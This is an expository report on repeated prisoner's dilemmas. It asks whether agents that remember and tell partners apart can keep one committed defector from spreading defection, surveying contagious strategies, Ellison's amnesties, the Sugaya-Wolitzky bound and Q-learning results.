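# Whether learners that tell their opponents apart can contain defection in repeated social dilemmas

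## The dilemma, the population and what an agent can know about its partner

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player version. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it by presenting the payoffs as prison sentences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor makes the same offer to two robbery suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. They both get early parole if both confess, and token sentences if both stay silent. Each suspect therefore does better by confessing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither confessed.

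When the same two agents play repeatedly, each has a reason to cooperate, because the other can retaliate later against a defection. Cooperation is harder to sustain in a population where partners change from round toround. One agent that always defects may provoke its victims into defecting against partners who never harmed them, and those partners may do the same. Agents that tell their partners apart might stop this spread at the first victim. Whether they do depends on what they know about a partner and on what causes defection to spread.

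### The game and its repetition

Each player chooses to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). The letters T, R, P and S stand for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. With the values 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
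| Agent cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Agent defects | T = 4 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns an agent one more point than cooperating, whatever its partner does, but two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play, *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) also requires 2R > T + S, so that two agents cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

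Other notations describe the same game. Biologists write that a cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) uses b = 3 and c = 1, which gives payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Adding 1 to each gives the matrix above. Economists often set mutual cooperation to 1 and mutual defection to 0, and write g for the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and l for the loss from cooperating with a defector. On that scale, the matrix has g = l = 1/2.

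If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Theorists therefore model games with no fixed end and use a discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. Experimenters get the same effect by ending the game at random. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9 in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) and 0.95 in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009).

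Four strategies recur throughout the literature:

- Always-defect (ALLD) defects in every round; an agent that follows it whatever happens is a committed defector.
- Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.
- Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) does the same but forgives a defection with some probability q.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects against that partner for good.

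Against grim trigger, a defector earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, while a cooperator earns 3 throughout. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) gives the general condition δ > c/b, which yields the same threshold. Generous tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if q, its probability of forgiving a defection, is no higher than 1 − c/(bδ), or about 0.63 at δ = 0.9. Above that, defecting and waiting to be forgiven earns more than cooperating.

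These sums assume that the same two agents keep meeting. Camera and Gioffré (2024) point out that fixed partners can deter cheating by sanctioning each other directly, while strangers who separate after one encounter cannot. Under random matching, agents are randomly re-paired each round. In the version in Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023), players see what happened in their own matches but not whom they played.

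Random matching also makes meetings with the same partner less frequent. In a population of N agents, any two meet in a given round with probability m = 1/(N − 1), so the weight an agent gives to its next meeting with the same partner falls from δ to mδ/(1 − (1 − m)δ). This weight is 0.86 for Camera and Casari's groups of four. It is 0.41 for the groups of 14 in Duffy and Ochs, which would be only just above the threshold of 1/3 for the matrix above.

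### Five levels of information

Reiter and colleagues illustrate the problem with three players. Bob plays in turn with Alice, who has cooperated with him, and Charlie, who has defected. In the version used here, Charlie always defects, and Bob plays tit-for-tat as far as his information allows. Bob has just played Charlie and now meets Alice again.

| What Bob has to go on | What he does to Alice |
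|---|---|
| None: one value estimate per action | The same as he would do to anyone; each loss to Charlie makes cooperation less likely |
| Pooled memory: "my last partner defected" | Defects |
| Partner-specific memory: "Alice cooperated with me, Charlie did not" | Cooperates |
| Public record: Alice's last act towards anyone | Cooperates, unless Alice has just paid Charlie back |
| Identity label: "this is agent 1" | Whatever he has learned to do to agent 1; at first, nothing in particular |

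An agent at the lowest level is a stateless learner, which conditions its action on neither its partner nor the past. If Bob followed a fixed rule of this kind, nothing Charlie did could change how Bob treats Alice. If Bob learns, Charlie can change it. Suppose Bob values cooperation at 2.9 and defection at 2.7, and after each action moves his estimate for that action one tenth of the way towards the payoff he receives. He cooperates with Charlie, gets 0, and his estimate for cooperation drops to 2.61. Bob now prefers to defect against Alice too, although he stores no information about either of them.

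With pooled memory, Bob remembers recent encounters but does not sort them by partner. Pal and colleagues call this kind of behaviour generalized reciprocity. Its simplest form is a version of tit-for-tat that repeats the last partner's move on the next partner, so Bob punishes Alice if Charlie has just defected against him, and rewards Charlie if Alice has just cooperated. The contagious strategy is an unforgiving variant in which a single defection by any partner makes the agent defect against everyone from then on.

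An agent with partner-specific memory keeps a separate private record of what each partner did to it. For example, after Bob loses one round to Charlie, he defects against Charlie but keeps cooperating with Alice. In the model by Reiter and colleagues, each player keeps a two-state memory for every partner, and "crosstalk" occurs when the state for one partner replaces the state for another.

With a public record, Bob would have known to be wary of Charlie before they first met, which he could not have learned from private memory. But a bare list of acts leaves out the reasons for them. If Alice rightly defected against Charlie in her latest encounter, Bob sees only a defection next to her name. If he follows a simple rule of defecting against recent defectors, he will defect against Alice even though she was defending herself. Observers can also misread encounters they were not part of.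 Pal and colleagues include this error in their model, but assume that players do not misread their own encounters.

Bob can use an identity label to recognize which individual he faces, but the label contains no information about how that individual has behaved. Son and colleagues give their learners the label as a binary number, so opponent 13 in a population of 32 appears as 01101. Bob's response to the number depends on the payoffs he has come to associate with it. He may learn to cooperate with Alice and defect against Charlie, but he may also learn that Alice never retaliates, and exploit her.

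### Memory without identity, identity without memory

In a fixed pair, an agent that remembers the last round also knows who it played, because its partner never changes. Under random matching, an agent can remember a defection without knowing which opponent defected. In *Learning through Probing* (2018), for example, each learner's state held the previous four interactions, and the learner had no other information about who its opponent was. Partner-specific memory requires both a record of past actions and a way to match each action to the partner who took it.

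Epstein's *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise treats memory of past play and "tags" that distinguish cooperators from defectors as separate aids to cooperation. Its agents have neither. The architecture that Son and colleagues use for partner selection separates history from identity in the network's input, which has two numbers for every remembered action of the opponent and, where the experiment includes identity, five more for the label. Son and colleagues can therefore lengthen the history without adding the label, or add the label while keeping the history at a single action.

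Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) proves that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome when agents carry what it calls labels, such as a reputation or a licence. These labels change systematically with conduct, so in this report's terms they are public records, unlike a bare index number, which stays the same however its owner behaves.

People respond to the difference between these levels. Camera and Casari paired subjects at random within groups of four and varied what they could see. Some saw only their own encounters, some also saw every action in the group without names, and some saw named individual histories. Only the named histories raised cooperation. Even with this public record, subjects mostly used it as a partner-specific memory: the average subject tended strongly to defect against opponents who had cheated her and to disregard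 what they had done in other matches.

### Three processes that pass for one

Researchers speak of defection "spreading" in at least three senses, and evidence about one need not carry over to the others.

Under fixed rules, the agents never change strategy; only their states change. Pei describes the contagious strategy as a rule with two private states. A player starts in the cooperative state, stays there while he has seen only mutual cooperation, and otherwise defects. Contagion, the passing of defection from one pair to another through an agent that belongs to both, then spreads as fast as agents meet. Containment under fixed rules means that Charlie's pairs settle into defection while all other pairs go on cooperating. A failure of containment could not have been detected in much of the older theory, because its models don't allow defection to pass between pairs. *Dynamics of cooperation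 in concurrent games* points out that most work on reciprocity studies one repeated game at a time or treats a player's several games as independent.

A learner changes its rule as it plays. A Q-learner estimates from its own rewards how much each action is worth in each situation it can distinguish, and its behaviour shifts as those estimates change. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), neural-network learners that first trained against a random opponent moved from always defecting to Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats an action after a good result and switches after a bad one. A committed defector can instead lower a learner's estimate of what cooperation is worth over many rounds, without any single act of retaliation. Defection is contained among learners only if cooperating with Alice is still worth more to Bob than defecting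 after his losses to Charlie. An agent with one estimate for all partners can meet that condition only if its good encounters outweigh its bad ones.

Imitation works through success. Bob compares his payoff with another agent's and may adopt that agent's strategy, even if the two have never met. Son and colleagues note that this requires access to other agents' payoffs, which reinforcement learning does not. In the rule that Reiter and colleagues use, a learner with payoff π_L copies a role model with payoff π_R with probability

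1 / (1 + exp(−s(π_R − π_L))),

where s measures how strongly payoffs count. Take 16 agents, s = 1 and the matrix above. If Charlie's 15 partners cooperate unconditionally, he averages 4 and each of them 2.8, and one who compares himself with Charlie copies him with probability 0.77. If they play tit-for-tat with partner-specific memory, Charlie's long-run average is 1 against their 2.87, and the probability falls to 0.13. Containment here means that defection earns less than cooperation, so that the defecting strategy tends to die out instead of gaining followers. At 0.13 an occasional convert remains possible.

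### Counting the defections that matter

Containment means that defection stays within pairs that include the defector the experimenter put in. Learners that become defectors don't count, because if Bob copied Charlie and became a defector, every pair with Bob in it would include a defector. Containment would then hold by definition even after the whole population had converted.

We can test this by adding one committed defector to a population and counting the defections in the pairs that do not include it. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs. Charlie, the defector, is in 15 of them, so only defections in the other 105 count.

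The defection rate for the whole population is a poor measure of containment because it depends on the size of the group. If all pairs meet equally often, perfect containment still leaves mutual defection in an eighth of all encounters among 16 agents, and in half of them among four. A rate of one half would therefore be the best possible result in the small group, but in the large one it would mean that defection had spread to 45 of the 105 pairs that don't include Charlie. Many studies report only population totals or payoffs, so readers have to infer from these how well defection was contained.

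The count also needs a comparison run without Charlie, since learners may defect against each other even with no committed defector present. Only the difference between the runs can be attributed to him. Charlie must keep defecting throughout the test. Pei separates independent slips, in which any player may defect by accident in any period, from commitment types that always defect. A population that forgives can recover from a slip, but a committed defector provokes his partners again at every meeting. Defection may therefore still be spreading at an early count, so the test has to run until the figures settle.

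## Why stateless learners drift to defection, and what one round of memory changes

The comparison run without Charlie matters most for stateless learners, because a population of them can end up defecting even without a committed defector. Two stateless learners that keep meeting each other sometimes avoid this, but learners that keep meeting and remember their last round can sustain cooperation much better, provided they learn slowly and give enough weight to the future.

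### How exploration finds defection

In symbols, a stateless Q-learner that takes action a and receives a payoff r updates its estimate for that action, Q(a), as follows:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1, and was 0.1 in Bob's earlier example. At that rate, a new payoff makes up a tenth of the estimate for the action Bob used, and its weight shrinks by a tenth each time he uses that action again. At α = 1, the estimate equals the last payoff from that action.

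An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate might never find out what reward the other one gives, so learners also explore. Under the ε-greedy rule, an agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one it values more. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the less valued action about once in 20 rounds. Under the softmax rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. A softmax learner explores less when its estimates are further apart or the temperature is lower.

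Suppose all of Bob's partners cooperate. He values cooperation at 3 and has never defected, so his estimate for defection is still 0. Without exploration, he would always cooperate. With ε = 0.1, he occasionally defects and earns 4 each time. After k such trials at α = 0.1, his estimate for defection is 4(1 − 0.9^k), which passes 3 at the 14th trial, after about 280 rounds. Bob then prefers to defect, although nobody has defected against him.

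A stateless learner has the same incentive to switch to defection whatever share of its partners cooperates. If that share is x, cooperation earns 3x on average and defection earns 4x + (1 − x) = 1 + 3x, which is always 1 more. Under random matching in a large population, the learner's choice has almost no influence on what its next partner does. If x holds steady, the learner's estimates of the two payoffs therefore approach these averages, and it comes to prefer defection. Exploration alone is enough to start this shift, even if the population has no defectors at first.

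Adding Charlie brings the collapse forward by only about 20 rounds. With him among Bob's 15 partners, x is 14/15 and both actions earn 0.2 less, so defection still earns 1 more than cooperation. Bob's estimate for cooperation settles near 2.8, and his estimate for defection overtakes it at about the 13th trial instead of the 14th. Since the run without Charlie ends the same way, he accounts for hardly any of the defection among the others.

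### Two stateless learners that keep meeting

This calculation assumes that Bob meets the same share of cooperators whether he cooperates or defects. That can be false in a fixed pair, because Bob and Alice learn from the same rounds and their estimates become correlated. When both value cooperation more, they both cooperate and earn 3 each, and when both value defection more, they both defect and earn 1 each. Each then compares 3 with 1 instead of 3x with 1 + 3x.

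Two stateless learners can move from defection to cooperation if they both happen to explore cooperation in the same round. With an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, this happens about once in 400 rounds when both are defecting, and each then earns 3. If their estimates were 1 for defection and 0 for cooperation, a learning rate of α = 0.4 raises the estimate for cooperation to 1.2, so both keep cooperating and the estimate climbs towards 3. With α = 0.3, it reaches only 0.9 and both return to defecting. One such round is enough if (1 − α)S + αR > P, which means α > 1/3 when T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

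In *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game played by reinforcement learning agents*, Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues built on this condition, which Moriyama had derived in earlier work. With α = 0.25, P = 1 and S = 0, the condition required R to exceed 4, and they chose R = 4.1 and T = 5. Pairs of ε-greedy learners with ε = 0.1 played 100 runs of 1,000 games. Both agents cooperated in about 11% of the games, compared with the 0.25% that exploration alone would produce if both always preferred defection.

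A single accidental defection often did not end a spell of cooperation. The exploring agent earned T, which raised its estimate for defection, but under these settings it could take up to six such defections for that estimate to exceed the one for cooperation. Cooperative spells lasted 73 games on average. The condition makes cooperation possible, but the agents still defected against each other in 83% of all games.

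How the agents explore also matters. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) characterizes where two stateless learners end up as they gradually stop exploring. Under the ε-greedy rule, they always end in defection. To leave mutual defection, both agents must explore at the same time, and the probability of that is of order ε². One agent exploring alone can begin to undo mutual cooperation. As ε shrinks, the agents therefore leave defection far less often than they leave cooperation. The 11% that Moriyama and colleagues found is compatible with this proof because their agents never stopped exploring.

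Softmax learners can end in cooperation. For two learners with equal learning rates and temperatures, the 2021 working paper of the same title gives the condition in closed form. Let n be the number of mutual cooperations in a row that an agent needs to raise its estimate for cooperation from S to P, and let q₁, …, qₙ be its estimates before each of them. The pair ends in cooperation if

2[(P − q₁) + … + (P − qₙ)] < R − P

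and in defection if the left side is larger. If the two sides are equal, either outcome can last. The left side measures how unlikely it is that both agents explore their way out of mutual defection, and the right side how unlikely it is that one of two cooperators tries defecting.

With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 1/3 or more, one mutual cooperation is enough. The left side is then 2(1 − 0) = 2 and the right side is 3 − 1 = 2, a tie. Below 1/3, the agents need more than one, so the left side grows and they end in defection. Raising the reward slightly to R = 3.5 breaks the tie, and the pair ends in cooperation at any learning rate above about 0.21. For any payoffs, a low enough learning rate leads to defection.

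This condition does not include the temptation T, whereas the textbook condition for cooperation in a repeated game, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), includes T but not S. Dolgopolov suggests that experimenters could vary the payoffs to test whether people learn like Q-learners or reason about the repeated game.

### What random matching leaves of the effect

At α = 0.4, Bob and Alice's accidental cooperation has just raised both their estimates of cooperation's value to 1.2. In a population of 16, the chance that they meet again in the next round is 1/15. Bob will more likely meet someone who still defects. If so, he cooperates, earns 0, and his estimate falls to 0.72, below the value of defection. His choices are correlated only with Alice's, so cooperating would have rewarded him only if random matching had paired them again.

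A simulation of a much larger population supports this, with one qualification. *The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma* (Di, Guan and colleagues, 2024) simulated 10,000 ε-greedy learners in a well-mixed population, where any agent can meet any other. In each round, every agent chose an action, played it against n randomly drawn opponents and updated its estimate for that action with the average payoff. Half of the agents cooperated at the start, and all estimates began at 0.

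These agents are stateless learners, at the lowest of the five levels of information, although Di and colleagues describe them as having memory because each estimate sums up past payoffs.

When each agent met few opponents per round, cooperation almost disappeared. Above a threshold number of opponents, the share of cooperators instead rose and fell in cycles. In one cycle of a little over a hundred rounds, it jumped to 72%, stayed high for a while and then collapsed. The results differ because, with few opponents, an agent's average payoff depends on whom it happened to meet, and Di and colleagues found it uncorrelated with the share of cooperators in the population. With many opponents, these chance differences average out and the payoff tracks that share.

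The cycles can occur even though defection always earns more than cooperation in the same round, because a learner compares estimates that it may have formed at different times. While most agents cooperate, they update their estimate for cooperation almost every round and their estimate for defection only when they explore, so they are slow to discover that defection earns more. Once some of them switch, the remaining cooperators earn less and more of them switch too.

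Defection then pays less as well, because there are fewer cooperators left to exploit. A defector now seldom updates its estimate for cooperation, so that estimate still reflects rounds when more agents cooperated and can become higher than its estimate for defection. If only one agent goes back to cooperating, it earns almost nothing and soon stops. But if enough agents happen to go back in the same round, cooperation pays well and they continue.

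This resembles the accident that starts cooperation in a fixed pair. When everyone's payoff reflects the same population, thousands of estimates can move together as Bob's and Alice's did. The parallel is limited, though, because Di and colleagues explain the cycles with equations in which S equals P, so defection's payoff advantage disappears along with the cooperators. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the advantage stays at 1, which should make recovery harder, although their simulations also produced substantial average cooperation when S was below P.

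Random matching usually gives each agent one opponent per round. That is at the low end of the range Di and colleagues studied, where cooperation disappears, so the correlation between learners does not prevent defection in a stateless population under ordinary random matching. The correlation returns only when every agent samples so much of the population each round that all of them learn from nearly the same payoffs.

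### One round of memory in a fixed pair

The rules of a game fix the available actions, but the modeller chooses the learner's "state", meaning what it perceives before it acts. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, call this choice central to how reinforcement learning works. A learner with too little information can't respond to its surroundings, but too much may exceed what it can remember and learn.

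In a fixed pair, one round of memory gives four states: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move first. The learner keeps an estimate for each action in each state, eight in all, and updates them by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the state that follows and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The new term adds the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent can now learn that defecting today leads to a state in which its partner defects tomorrow.

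Four states and two actions allow 16 strategies, and so 256 pairs. Meylahn (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, checked which pairs are absorbing. A pair is absorbing if the estimates each agent forms while both follow their strategies give neither a reason to change. Exactly three pairs are absorbing, and in each, both agents use the same strategy. The last column applies Meylahn's conditions to the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0.

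| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Absorbing when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | Always |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | δ > 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | δ > 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | Never |

The general conditions are δ > (T − R)/(T − P) for grim trigger and δ > (T − R)/(R − P) for win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov).

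Tit-for-tat fails because a Q-learner whose opponent plays it can find a better strategy. Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat, and Alice has just defected by accident. She will cooperate next, copying Bob's last move. If Bob retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other, and he earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. If he forgives her, he earns 3 in every round, which is worth more when δ is above 1/3. When δ is below 1/3, he does better by defecting after mutual cooperation, where tit-for-tat would cooperate.

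Only win-stay, lose-shift sustains cooperation once agents explore. After one accidental defection, both agents defect once and then return to cooperation. Two grim-trigger agents stay in mutual defection until both happen to cooperate in the same round. For ε = 0.1, Meylahn reports that the dominant outcome occupies more than 99% of rounds for each absorbing pair, but the probabilities printed for grim trigger sum to 1.13. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives mutual defection in 88% of rounds and mutual cooperation in 2.5%. The same calculation for win-stay, lose-shift gives mutual cooperation in about 82%.

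An absorbing pair of strategies is of little use if learners never reach it. Meylahn traced the strategies of two agents that repeatedly switch to the best reply to each other's current strategy, with payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0. At δ = 0.2, every starting pair led to always-defect within two steps. At δ = 0.4, grim trigger was also absorbing, but no other pair led to it.

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that learners can get from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift. The proof requires δ to be high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be absorbing, and starting estimates that are "optimistic", meaning higher than continued defection would justify. In full, the conditions on the starting estimates are:

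- Q(DD, C) lies between P/(1 − δ) and (P + δR)/(1 − δ²).
- Q(CC, C) lies between (P + δR)/(1 − δ²) and R/(1 − δ), and is higher than Q(DD, D).

With 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.6, the three bounds are 2.5, 4.375 and 7.5. Suppose the agents start with estimates of 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting after DD, and of 6 and 7 after CC. They also prefer defection after CD and DC, so they begin by defecting in every state. Without exploration, they then go through three phases:

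1. Both agents defect, and their estimate for defecting after DD falls from 4 towards 2.5. When it drops below 3, they start to cooperate after DD.
2. They now cooperate after DD and defect after CC, so they alternate between the two states. Their estimate for defecting after CC falls from 7 towards 4.375, and when it drops below 6 they start to cooperate after CC as well.
3. They cooperate in every round, and their estimate for doing so rises towards 7.5. They have reached win-stay, lose-shift and have no reason to leave it.

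The agents never visit CD or DC along the way, so they still defect in those states, as win-stay, lose-shift requires. The proof is weaker when the agents explore. If α and ε are small enough, the agents very probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating strategy of the second phase, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. In simulations with ε = 0.2, no run reached cooperation.

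The proof also assumes that both agents share one table of estimates. An update from either agent's experience therefore changes the estimates for both, which builds in the correlation that separate learners have to develop. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave each agent its own table and started all estimates near zero, which on their payoff scale is the value of constant mutual defection. They varied the learning rate and the discount factor, set ε to 0.01 in the measured rounds, and averaged 50 runs for each combination.

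Ding and colleagues found that agents with a low learning rate and a high discount factor sustained high cooperation by acting much like win-stay, lose-shift. Agents with a high learning rate and a low discount factor defected throughout, and those with low values of both cooperated some of the time. Agents also became more tolerant of their partner's defections before cooperation broke down. The game was milder than the one with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Win-stay, lose-shift is absorbing in it when the discount factor δ exceeds 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the other game.

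Stateless learners need a high learning rate, because a single lucky round has to change which action each agent prefers. Learners with one round of memory do better with a low rate, because an agent can learn what follows from its actions only if its partner's behaviour stays predictable for long enough.

Win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against Charlie if an agent follows it as a fixed rule. The agent tries cooperating again after each round of mutual defection, so it averages 0.5 points per round while Charlie averages 2.5. A Q-learner always paired with Charlie does better, because cooperating after DD keeps earning 0 and the agent lowers its estimate of that action until it always defects. But what it learns is suited only to playing Charlie, and if Bob applies the same eight estimates to Alice, he will defect against her too.

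## Agents that remember defection but cannot tell partners apart

When Bob applies to Alice what he learned from Charlie, he passes defection on by accident. Game theorists have studied agents that pass it on deliberately. If partners change every round and nobody can recognize anyone, Bob can only retaliate against whoever comes next. If everyone does this, one defection eventually ruins cooperation for the whole population, including the player who started it. That prospect may keep rational players, who maximize their own discounted payoffs, from ever defecting, but it cannot stop Charlie.

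### How one defection reaches everyone

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori proved that a community can sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only its own experience. The agents use the contagious strategy, in which they cooperate until any partner defects and then defect against everyone permanently.

Suppose 15 players follow the contagious strategy and the 16th is Charlie. In round 1 he exploits Bob, while the other 14 cooperate with each other. In round 2 Bob defects too. Unless he and Charlie meet again, each of them exploits someone who was still cooperating, so four players defect in round 3. A rational player who defected once would start the same process, because players following the strategy keep defecting after their own defections as well as their partners'.

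Since each defector meets only one player per round, the number of defectors can at most double, as Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, point out. At first it nearly does, because almost everyone a defector meets is still cooperating. With k defectors among N players, the expected number of new ones is k(N − k)/(N − 1), which is close to k while k is small. Later, defectors increasingly meet each other and the growth slows. For 16 players, Kandori's formulas, which Duffy and Ochs reproduce, give these averages:

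| Round | Most defectors possible | Average number of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 16 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 16 | 14.4 |
| 7 | 16 | 15.7 |

All 16 players are defecting after 5.7 rounds on average. A population a thousand times as large would add only about ten rounds to the doubling phase. Containment fails completely, since all 105 pairs without Charlie end up defecting. On average, Charlie meets only 3.8 players while they are still cooperating, and the other 11 or so pick up defection from someone else.

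### Why the threat can deter a rational player

Now suppose Charlie is absent and Alice considers defecting. She can exploit each cooperator only once, because her victim defects from then on. However long the game lasts, she earns the temptation payoff of 4 in only 3.8 rounds on average. In every other round she earns 1, but she could have earned 3 by cooperating.

Camera and Gioffré express this with a "contact rate" φ, the discounted share of future rounds in which a defector meets a cooperator. Alice's average payoff is 4φ + 1(1 − φ), or 1 + 3φ, if she defects and 3 if she cooperates, so she gains nothing by defecting when φ is at most 2/3. For 16 players, this requires a discount factor δ of about 0.73 or more. At δ = 0.9, φ is 0.32 and Alice would average 1.97 by defecting. In a fixed pair, grim trigger deters her at any δ above 1/3. The contagious strategy needs a higher δ because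 several rounds pass before her defection spreads back to her.

### Why a victim might keep quiet

The threat works only if Alice's victims would carry it out. Suppose she cheats Bob in the first round. He knows that they are the only two players in the defecting state, so his next partner is very probably a cooperator. Defecting would turn that partner into a defector, while cooperating would slow the collapse and leave Bob more cooperators to exploit later.

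With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Bob loses 1 point by cooperating once, whatever his next partner does. The benefit of cooperating comes later, so it counts for more if he is patient. So patience, which makes Alice less willing to cheat, also makes Bob less willing to punish. In a population of 16, Bob prefers to spread defection only if δ is below about 0.95. Given the condition for Alice, the contagious strategy is an equilibrium for δ between about 0.73 and 0.95, meaning that no player gains by departing from it, even after someone has defected.

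Kandori solved the problem by lowering S, the sucker's payoff from cooperating with a defector, enough that Bob won't risk cooperating. With 16 players, Bob's chance of meeting the one other defector right after the first defection is only 1/15, so S would have to drop from 0 to about −2.3 when δ is close to 1. Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

### Ellison's amnesties

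In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), Glenn Ellison kept punishment credible by shortening it rather than changing the payoffs. In Pei's presentation of the model, all players see the same random number at the end of each round. With probability p, the number is too low and the punishment continues. Otherwise, everyone goes back to cooperating.

A player who switches to defection now matters only until the next amnesty, so the incentives depend only on the product δp. Players with δ = 0.99 are too patient for Kandori's version in the example above, but with p = 0.8 they behave as if δ were 0.79, which is inside the workable range. Ellison proved that a suitable p always exists if players are patient enough, whatever the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and the size of the population. His proof uses the fact that one more defector matters less when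 many players are already defecting. If p is set so that a player is just willing to cooperate when nobody else defects, that player will prefer to defect once somebody does.

Ellison then showed that players can do without the random number by treating the rounds as several separate, interleaved games. With 20 such games, rounds 1, 21, 41 and so on form one game, and rounds 2, 22, 42 and so on form another. Players punish a defection in round 1 only in rounds 21, 41 and so on. Since these rounds are 20 apart, the effective discount factor is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, which is again within the range.

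These changes also make cooperation less fragile. Under Kandori's strategy, a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. With amnesties, players recover from accidents, and if accidents are rare enough, they cooperate most of the time. Without the shared random number, cooperation eventually collapses in each of the separate games, but Pei reports that average payoffs stay close to those of full cooperation if players are patient and errors are rare.

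Ellison conceded that this reasoning applies only to occasional errors. If a single "crazy" player always defected, the contagious strategies would not support cooperation. He thought this problem was probably more important in practice than occasional errors, and harder to overcome. After each amnesty, Charlie would start the contagion again. In the example with 16 players and p = 0.8, amnesties come every five rounds on average. If the other 15 players kept to the rule, about 45% of them would be defecting in an average round.

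Pei explains that after an amnesty, players who blame past defections on accidents expect almost everyone to cooperate. Players who suspect that some others always defect have to guess how many from their own encounters, and someone who has met many defectors may see no point in cooperating again.

### Why no anonymous strategy solves the problem

Kandori and Ellison studied particular strategies, so a better one might have coped with Charlie. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) modeled a large anonymous population in which every player is either rational or a committed defector, and nobody can see which. They showed that no strategy can cope if the players are sufficiently unsure how many committed defectors there are.

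They use the economists' scale, on which mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, and write G and L for the gain from cheating a cooperator and the loss from being cheated. In every Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, the average payoff U satisfies

U ≤ [(1 + G) / min{G, L}] × Δ

- U is the payoff per round that a rational player can expect, averaged over all players.
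- (1 + G)/min{G, L} depends only on the stakes of the game. It equals 2 when G = L = 1, and 3 for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, which correspond to G = L = 1/2.
- Δ measures how much one extra defector would stand out. A rational player assigns a probability to each possible number of committed defectors among the others. Adding one defector shifts this whole distribution up by one. Δ is the total variation distance between the original and the shifted distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. It is near 1 if an extra defector would be obvious and near 0 if the players' uncertainty would hide one.

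The discount factor does not appear, so more patience cannot raise the limit.

Suppose each member of a very large population is independently a committed defector with the same small probability, and let n be their expected number. Then Δ is about 1/e for n = 1 and about 1/√(2πn) for larger n. With G = L = 1:

| Expected committed defectors | Δ | Upper limit on average payoff | Payoff from the contagious strategy, very patient players |
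|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.16 | Practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.08 | Practically 0 |

The last column gives the probability that the population contains no committed defector, because a single one makes the contagious strategy fail.

### Anonymous cooperation as a public good

The proof treats cooperation as a public good. Because agents cannot tell partners apart, Alice cannot direct her cooperation towards those who deserve it, so it benefits all the others equally. Nor can anyone direct punishment at her. If she stops cooperating, she loses only as much as everyone else does from one more defector.

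With G = L = 1, defectors earn at least twice as much as rational players in the same population. If rational players cooperate in a fraction x of their encounters, they average x against each other, and a defector averages 2x against them. Against committed defectors, a rational player earns at most 0 and another defector earns exactly 0. Alice will therefore keep to her strategy only if becoming a defector would cut payoffs by at least half, averaged over the numbers of defectors she considers possible.

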